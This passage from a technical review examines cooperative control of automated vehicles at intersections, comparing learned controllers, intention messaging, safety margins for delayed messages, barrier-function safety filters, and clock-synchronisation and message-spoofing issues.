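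In their 90-vehicle simulation, Fan and colleagues ran 45 episodes and split the human-driven vehicles equally into hesitant, normal and aggressive drivers. The table compares SIGN-MAPPO with a version without intention messages and five other controllers. Crossing times include only vehicles that got across:

| Controller | Vehicles across | Vehicles in collisions | Average crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
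| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.28 s |
| SIGN-MAPPO without intention messages | 90.77% | 1.22% | 35.85 s |
| Arrival-time rule | 100.00% | 0.20% | 97.47 s |
| First come, first served | 92.30% | 1.17% | 58.18 s |
| Existing learned controller for mixed traffic, retrained | 92.56% | 0.00% | 52.89 s |
| Learned policy with a simple network, no intentions | 74.64% | 3.89% | 31.13 s |
| Learned policy with attention, no intentions | 73.04% | 6.68% | 30.00 s |

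Removing the intention messages raised the number of vehicles in collisions from about 4 to 49 out of 4,050, and the number that failed to cross within the ten-minute limit from about 100 to 374. Intention messages therefore seem to prevent many standoffs as well as collisions.

The last two controllers in the table also lack intention information, but they differ from SIGN-MAPPO in other ways, so intentions alone may not explain their poor results. The retrained controller had no collisions, which shows that vehicles can cross safely without SIGN-MAPPO's particular intention exchange, but that controller was slower and left more vehicles waiting. IntNet also did better than methods that share only states, though that comparison did not isolate the effect of intentions either.

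Removing intention messages did a lot of harm, but losing half of them or delaying them by up to 180 ms hardly mattered. A CAV keeps the last intention it received, and a waiting car's choice often stays the same for much longer than the 0.1 s between messages. If half of all messages are lost independently, the chance of missing five in a row is only 3%. A longer silence could do more harm, especially if a car changed from Stop to Go during it.

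Late or lost state messages mainly made crossings take longer. SIGN-MAPPO keeps using the last record it received, so at the target speed of 50 km/h (13.89 m/s), a delay of 180 ms leaves a vehicle's recorded position 2.5 m behind its true one. But most vehicles in the simulation were much slower, taking 35 s on average to drive the last 55 m before the stop line and cross the intersection, which is about 2 m/s. At that speed, the same delay causes an error of less than 0.4 m. The test is therefore weaker evidence about fast-moving traffic than the target speed suggests.

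### Is constant speed to blame for the slow crossings?

The arrival-time rule in the table comes closest to relying on constant velocity alone. It estimates a vehicle's arrival as

*d*/max(*v*, *v*ₘᵢₙ),

where *d* is its distance, *v* its speed and *v*ₘᵢₙ a minimum speed that prevents division by zero. If two conflicting vehicles would arrive too close together, the one with lower priority stops.

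About 8 vehicles collided under this rule, compared with about 4 for SIGN-MAPPO, a difference that could easily be chance. A crude constant-speed estimate can therefore be safe when the rule using it is cautious enough, but here vehicles took much longer to cross.

Part of the delay may come from the estimate itself. If *v*ₘᵢₙ were 1 m/s, a car standing 5 m away would have an estimated arrival time of 5 s, although it could get there in 2 s by accelerating at 2.5 m/s². But the required gap probably matters more. When cars are waiting at the line in several lanes, their estimated arrival times are similar, so the rule holds back most of those with conflicting routes.

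The comparison can't separate these causes, because the two controllers differ in almost everything else. SIGN-MAPPO has a learned policy, intention messages, predictions of what human drivers will do, and a different ranking. It also uses a simple motion forecast, projecting vehicles' motion along their routes within fixed limits on speed and acceleration.

A fairer test would keep the same controller and change only how it estimates arrival times. Even that would not show how well constant-velocity prediction fills the gaps between messages, which is a separate use of the same assumption.

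The simulation also leaves out route ambiguity, because the state records include the planned turn even for human-driven vehicles.

### Human drivers who change their minds

SIGN-MAPPO must predict when a human driver will enter the intersection. It uses a small neural network that takes up to 3 s of the vehicle's movement, including how often it has stopped, started or hesitated, and predicts whether the vehicle will enter within the next second.

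In a test on 820 pieces of recorded simulation, the network detected 144 of the 162 entries. It missed the other 18, and a missed entry can cause a collision. Its reported accuracy implies that it also raised about 173 false alarms, which can cause delays, so more than half of its warnings were wrong. Even a correct warning one second ahead is too late for a CAV that is 10 m from the zone and travelling at 10 m/s.

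The predictions still helped when 65% of human drivers were hesitant. Removing them raised the share of vehicles in collisions from 0.09% to 0.34% and the average crossing time from 43.90 to 49.88 s. The separate check also changed half of the CAVs' choices, up from about a third.

In the stress test, which combined heavy traffic, mostly aggressive drivers and sudden manoeuvres, 8.42% of vehicles collided. The rate was 0.10% with heavy traffic alone and 0.36% with mostly aggressive drivers alone. Fan and colleagues did not test sudden manoeuvres separately, but they are probably the main cause, perhaps because heavy traffic leaves less room to react to them.

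The CAVs did not become more cautious in response. The average crossing took 43.07 s in the stress test, compared with 44.70 s in ordinary heavy traffic. Some of the human drivers set off and then braked, which can make a CAV's decision wrong twice within a few seconds.

### Coordinating from motion data alone

The July 2026 system by Lifshits and colleagues suggests that cars may not need to communicate their intentions. Its central network plans using only positions and velocities, and the four-number plan is the only information a controlled car receives about the others.

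The system had no collisions in 100 test episodes, while two other learned methods had collisions in 31 and 35. Crossings took 7.8 s on average, compared with about 13 s for the other two methods. The system had trained with three controlled cars, but when it controlled five, all five got across in 94% of episodes.

This shows that motion data can be enough when one computer plans for everyone. The central network does not have to predict how another decision-maker will react to its plan, so the loop between A and B can't arise in the same way. The plan also largely replaces an intention message, since it influences which cars speed up and which slow down. The result does not show that cars that each make their own decisions could do without intention messages.

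To find out how much the plan matters, Lifshits and colleagues replaced it with other numbers while leaving the cars' policy unchanged. The average reward per episode was 56.6 with the real plan, 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with zeros. The result with random numbers suggests that the plan is not essential. A car loses 300 points in a collision, so the drop of 31 points is consistent with only about one extra collision in every ten episodes. The reward was much lower with zeros, but that may be because zeros were an unusual input that made the cars drive badly.

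The tests were also easier than real traffic. Two of the five vehicles in the main test always drove at 20 m/s, so constant-velocity prediction was exactly right for them. The central network did not receive planned turns, but it could have learned which turns belonged to which layout, because training and testing used the same 72 layouts, each with fixed starting positions and routes.

Drawing 100 episodes at random from 72 layouts gives about 54 distinct layouts on average. If nothing else varied between episodes, the collision-free result rests on about that many situations and a single training seed. Testing the system on new layouts, with drivers who react to the controlled cars, would show whether it can infer a turn or a decision to yield from motion alone.

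## Safety margins for outdated information

Even when two cars have agreed on who goes first, each relies on messages that may be old. Car A can estimate car B's position by assuming B has kept a constant velocity since its last message, then add a margin in case B has sped up or slowed down. The margin depends on how hard B can accelerate and brake.

### Where a neighbour can be

Suppose B reported a speed v and can brake at up to b and accelerate at up to a. After τ seconds, the distance s that it has driven satisfies

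vτ − ½bτ² ≤ s ≤ vτ + ½aτ².

The lower end applies until B could have stopped, at τ = v/b, and then stays at v²/2b. These two ends mark B's reachable interval, and the constant-velocity guess vτ always lies inside it. With v = 10 m/s, b = 8 m/s² and a = 3 m/s², the interval grows as follows:

| Message age | Constant-velocity guess | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
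| 0.1 s | 1 m | 0.96 m | 1.02 m | 0.06 m |
| 0.3 s | 3 m | 2.6 m | 3.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 4.0 m | 5.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 s | 10 m | 6.0 m | 11.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 6.3 m | 26.0 m | 19.8 m |

Researchers assume different acceleration and braking limits. *Predicted-occupancy grids for vehicle safety applications* (2025) assumes braking at up to 9 m/s² and acceleration at up to 4.5 m/s², which makes the interval 6.75 m wide after 1 s. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) estimates each vehicle's limits from its observed accelerations. This gives narrower intervals, but they may be too narrow if a driver who has only braked gently so far brakes hard.

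To go ahead of B, car A also has to allow for what B may do next. Suppose B's last message, sent 0.5 s ago, reported that it was 30 m from the conflict zone and travelling at 10 m/s. At constant velocity, B will arrive in 2.5 s. If it has been accelerating at 3 m/s² since then and keeps accelerating at that rate, it will arrive in 1.7 s, so A must be out of the zone by then. A new message showing B 25 m away at 10 m/s would give A only slightly longer, 1.9 s. Most of the margin therefore covers B's future behaviour, and fresher messages can't remove that part.

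### What wide margins cost

To cross behind B, A has to allow for B stopping inside the zone. A therefore can't predict a time by which B will certainly have left, so it has to wait until B is out.

If both cars reason this way, they may both stop and never move again. Suppose each is stopped 5 m from the zone and must travel another 9 m to clear it. Accelerating at 3 m/s², either car needs 3.1 s to clear the zone, but the other could enter it after 1.8 s. Neither can prove that going is safe, even with perfect messages. One of them has to commit to staying stopped, which shrinks its interval to almost nothing and lets the other go.

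Wide margins also reduce the number of cars that can cross. If each car travels at 10 m/s and needs 0.9 s to pass through a conflict zone, at most 4,000 cars can cross per hour. Adding the 1.4 m interval for a message age of 0.5 s lowers this to about 3,500, and adding the 5.5 m interval for 1 s lowers it to about 2,500. *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections* (2020) derives a more complete relation between capacity, latency and uncertainty about speed.

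In *Crossroads*, Andert, Khayatian and Shrivastava measured the margins needed by tenth-scale cars that drove at up to 3 m/s and took their speeds from an intersection manager. Each end of the car needed 75 mm for sensor and control errors, 3 mm for a clock error of 1 ms, and 450 mm for the delay of up to 150 ms between a car's request and the manager's reply. With all three margins, a car 0.57 m long took up 1.62 m of road.

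The 450 mm margin is unnecessary if the manager tells each car when to start following its instructions. Until then, the car keeps its current velocity, as Khayatian, Lou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Crossroads+*. The manager can therefore calculate where the car will be when it changes speed, however long the reply takes. Constant-velocity prediction works here because the car is programmed to hold its velocity. In simulations by Andert and colleagues, this method achieved 1.62 times the throughput of one that used the wide margins.

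*Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024) points out that an overly cautious vehicle might stop on its reserved path when it doesn't need to, which is safe for that vehicle but blocks those behind it. The paper's method therefore calculates a minimum as well as a maximum acceleration for each vehicle.

### Changing the policy's action as little as possible

A safety filter can apply a margin to a learned policy without replacing it. Many such filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive when the state x is safe. For h to qualify, the car must always have an available action that satisfies

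dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but when it reaches zero it may not fall any further.

At each step, the filter takes the policy's proposed acceleration u_ref and finds the acceleration u that

minimises ½(u − u_ref)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the car's speed and acceleration limits.

If the proposal already meets these conditions, the filter leaves it unchanged.

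Suppose A has to yield and must be able to stop before the zone. It is a distance d away at speed v and can rely on braking at 4 m/s², so a suitable function is h = d − v²/8, the distance left over after a full stop. Working out dh/dt turns the condition into

u ≤ 4(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 1 per second and v = 10 m/s, a policy that proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s² gets these results:

| Distance to the zone | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter's choice |
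|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.5 m | 3 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

The filter must take B's position and speed from the same worst case. Suppose B is ahead of A in the same exit lane and reported a speed of 10 m/s half a second ago. If B has been braking at 8 m/s² since then, it will stop 6.25 m beyond its reported position. If the filter instead assumes constant velocity for that half second and hard braking only afterwards, it will place B 5 m beyond the reported position, still moving at 10 m/s, and calculate a stop at 11.25 m. The estimate of B's current position is off by only 1 m, but combined with the outdated speed it puts the stopping point 5 m too far ahead.

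A's own brakes may also respond late. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) simulated a car following another, with a delay between each command and its effect. A filter that predicted the car's state at the end of the delay made the car behave as safely as one without delay. With an extra margin, the car stayed within its limits even when the filter assumed only half the true delay.

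### Looking ahead to a full stop

Many filters fail because they check only the next step. If h were the distance d to the zone, the condition would be v ≤ γd. With γ = 1 per second, a car could keep driving at 10 m/s until it was 10 m away, although it needs 12.5 m to stop.

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) solve this by predicting what would happen if every car braked to a stop after its next action. A car may take an action only if all the cars could then stop without touching. Each pair of cars divides the spare distance between them, so each can choose its action separately.

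The filter was tested on ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and collided often. In simulations of an intersection with 12 cars and a roundabout with 16, the policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre without a filter. Checking only one step ahead reduced this to 0.61, and checking ahead to a full stop reduced it to zero. The number of cars reaching their exits rose from 0.87 to 1.20 per second, so the filter did not slow traffic overall.

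Xu and colleagues then trained the policies further with the filter on, penalising each correction. The share of actions that the filter changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. Without the filter, the retrained policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89 before this training.

Their safety proof assumes that all cars cooperate and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. The required clearance between cars is only 10 cm. If other cars assumed that a car travelling at 50 km/h was still at its last reported position, their error would reach 10 cm in 7 ms. With constant-velocity prediction, the error would take 0.18 s to reach 10 cm if the car braked at 6 m/s². If messages were lost, two cars working from different messages could also divide the spare distance differently.

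### RSR-RSMARL: training with radio delays and a filter

*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* allows for delay in both the policy and the filter. Its system, RSR-RSMARL, trains policies in the driving simulator CARLA and runs them on one-tenth-scale cars without further training.

The researchers first measured radio delays of 10 to 20 ms between the small cars, which communicated over Wi-Fi. They expected delays of 50 to 200 ms on real road networks, so they also drew training delays from data on city traffic. For the small cars, the sending rate matters more than the radio delay, because at five messages per second the newest message can be over 0.2 s old even if none are lost.

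The policy chooses between keeping its lane, changing lanes, speeding up, braking and making an emergency stop. It trains with PPO and an additional network that estimates the worst outcome if the observations are wrong. A control barrier filter then checks the policy's command, using wider margins to allow for late data. If no safe action exists, the car makes an emergency stop. The reward penalizes each intervention by the filter.

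The table shows results from 50 simulated highway episodes. The "return" is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Two types of low-level controller carried out the policy's choices: PID, which corrects the current error, and MPC, which plans several steps ahead.

| Version | Delay | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | 1 step | 0 | 120.2 |
| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | 2 steps | 2 | 125.2 |
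| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | 5 steps | 1 | 161.9 |
| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | varying, 0 to 5 steps | 0 | 139.7 |
| RSR-RSMARL, PID | 2 steps | 2 | 129.5 |
| RSR-RSMARL, PID | varying, 0 to 5 steps | 0 | 124.2 |
| Trained with random noise instead of delays | 2 steps | 10 | 95.1 |
| Earlier method that does not model delay, MPC | 2 steps | 15 | 75.7 |
| No safety filter | 2 steps | 42 | 28.8 |

The filter made by far the largest difference. Training with delays also seems to have helped, although the earlier method may differ in other ways. The full system had too few collisions to show which delay was hardest. The system's return was highest with the longest fixed delay, probably because of chance differences between training runs, since older information can't make driving easier.

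A few collisions happened even with the filter, so its formal guarantee did not fully hold in these tests. The guarantee holds only if the upper limit on the delay and the limits on how the vehicles can move are correct, and if the filter can find an action that satisfies all its conditions. The paper does not explain which of these requirements failed, or give a formula for how much the margins widen with delay.

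With the full system, the small cars had no collisions on a three-lane highway or a two-lane oval, with up to two obstacles. Without the filter, they had one to three collisions in each setting. With the filter but no communication, they had one collision in each setting that had obstacles, and they took longer.

Filter interventions fell from 18.7% without communication to 11.4% with it, which suggests that knowing the neighbours' positions and speeds helped the policy propose safer actions. An intervention doesn't necessarily prevent a collision, so this fall doesn't measure how many collisions the messages prevented.

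All these tests involve keeping and changing lanes, with no crossing traffic. An emergency stop is a riskier fallback at an intersection because it can leave a car standing in another car's path.

### Margins based on probability

A margin can also limit the probability of a collision instead of covering the worst case. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a central manager that plans the cars' movements by optimisation rather than with a learned policy.

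The manager treats each car's state as a normal distribution with a mean and a covariance, which describes the size of the errors and how they are related. For each pair of cars, the expected distance D between their centres must satisfy

D ≥ 4 m + zσ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the two cars' relative position along the line between them, and z depends on the permitted collision probability, with a value of 1.28 for 10% and 3.09 for 0.1%. If each car's position has an independent error of 0.4 m along this line, σ is 0.57 m. The margin is then 0.7 m at 10% and 1.7 m at 0.1%.

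Every 0.1 s, the manager plans the next 2 s for all cars. The plan includes how each car should correct deviations, so the uncertainty grows more slowly. If a car's message is missing, the manager predicts the car's state from the last command it gave that car and increases the uncertainty. It doesn't need to assume constant velocity, because the command specified the acceleration.

When there are too few radio channels for every car to report at once, a scheduler chooses which cars report. It favours cars with uncertain states, cars inside the conflict area and cars that have reported less often. With ten channels, this scheduler led to about 25% fewer collisions than one based on message age.

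Bai and colleagues simulated 20 cars crossing an intersection, with enough channels for all of them. They used 500 runs to measure collisions and 200 to measure crossing times:

| Method | Collision probability | Time for all cars to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 5.0% | 18.9 s |
| Reserving space and time, with margins that grow with error | 7.0% | 32.2 s |
| Reserving space and time, without these margins | 9.0% | 27.1 s |
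| Standard planning under uncertainty | 11.0% | 21.1 s |

Of the two reservation methods, the one with growing margins had fewer collisions than the other but took 5 s longer. Bai and colleagues say that their method was faster than both because it planned all the cars' movements at once instead of one after another. They attribute its lower collision probability to a more precise model of how each car's uncertainty develops. Their method's lead of two percentage points over the next safest method could be due to chance. With only five channels, its collision probability rose to 9.4%.

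One collision per 20 runs is far too many for a real road. The rate was this high partly because the planner allowed a 10% collision probability for each pair of cars. In another test, which handled cars in batches of two, stricter limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% led to 4, 2 and 3 collisions in 500 runs. Bai and colleagues suggest that the strictest limit required margins so wide that the planner sometimes found no solution, but a difference of one collision is weak evidence.

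These margins cover measurement noise and small disturbances in cars that follow the manager's commands, but wouldn't cover a human driver who suddenly brakes or sets off.

### Errors that message age does not reveal

A reachable interval is only as accurate as the message age used to calculate it. Suppose B's clock is 0.3 s ahead of A's. A message that is really 0.5 s old then seems to be 0.2 s old, and A calculates that B has moved between 1.8 and 2.1 m. The true range is 4.0 to 5.4 m, so B is certainly outside A's calculated interval.

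Vehicles usually take their time from GPS. *Time Synchronization in 5G Wireless Edge* (2019) says that roadside equipment must provide a backup for when the signal is blocked. Two devices can also compare their clocks by exchanging messages. If A sends at t₁, B receives at t₂ and replies at t₃, and A receives the reply at t₄, B's clock is ahead by

½[(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)].

This assumes that both messages take equally long. If one takes 30 ms and the other 10 ms, the result is wrong by 10 ms, or 0.1 m at 10 m/s.

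Clocks also drift apart after this comparison. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 ms in an hour, and a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 0.7 m in that time. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) therefore estimates both the current difference between clocks and the rate of drift. If the remaining clock error is at most c, A can use τ − c for the lower end of the interval and τ + c for the upper end.

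Errors in the reported position and speed also require a wider interval. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) starts from a range of possible positions and speeds instead of single values. If B's position could be off by 0.5 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s, the interval after half a second widens from 4.0–5.4 m to 3.3–6.1 m. For a very recent message, almost all the uncertainty comes from the position error.

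False messages are harder to guard against than outdated ones because they can be up to date. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) simulated an attacker who created fake vehicles and added errors to reported data. The attack caused safety violations under an earlier barrier-function controller, but not under a version with a trust score for each vehicle.

The reachable interval can expose some false messages. If two of B's reports, half a second apart, place it 9 m further on, but it could have driven at most 5.4 m in that time, at least one report is wrong. An attacker can stay within the limits, though, by shifting the reported position a little at a time. A's sensors could detect that the reported position is wrong if B is in view, but not if B is behind a building.

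### When a message is too old

An extrapolated state should include the age of the message it is based on. Suppose A's estimate puts B 20 m from the zone at 10 m/s. If the message is 0.1 s old and the report was exact, B is within about 4 cm of that position. If the message is 2 s old, B could be anywhere from 14 to 34 m away. Without the age, a policy receives the same input in both cases and can't learn to be more careful in the second.

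The age limit should depend on how much position error A can tolerate. If B may be at most 1 m behind its predicted position and can brake at 8 m/s², the limit is √(2 × 1/8) = 0.5 s. But under the European rules, a waiting car may send only once per second. If it accelerates at up to 3 m/s², it can move at most 1.5 m in that second. Limiting the width of the interval of possible positions therefore works better than setting one age limit for all cars.

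If B's message passes the age limit while A can still stop before the zone, A should slow down and be ready to stop until it receives a new message or can see that the way is clear. If A is too close to stop in time, braking could leave it standing inside the zone, so it is usually safer to keep going and clear the zone quickly. A must therefore check the age of B's message before it reaches the point where it can no longer stop.

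Khayatian and colleagues use a similar rule in *Crossroads+*. A car that has had no reply from the manager by a set line on its approach must begin braking there, so that it stops before the intersection. A car that has not yet synchronised its clock must begin braking at an earlier line.

Short gaps need not cause much delay. In the *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, a car switches to a safe control mode when a message is missing and returns to normal once communication resumes. If one car misses f₁ messages and the other f₂, agreeing on who enters takes

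2⌈max(f₁, f₂)/2⌉ + 3

rounds of communication, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At 100 ms per round, this takes 0.3 s without losses and 0.7 s with three missed messages. In the example where a building blocked 40 messages, it would take 4.3 s.
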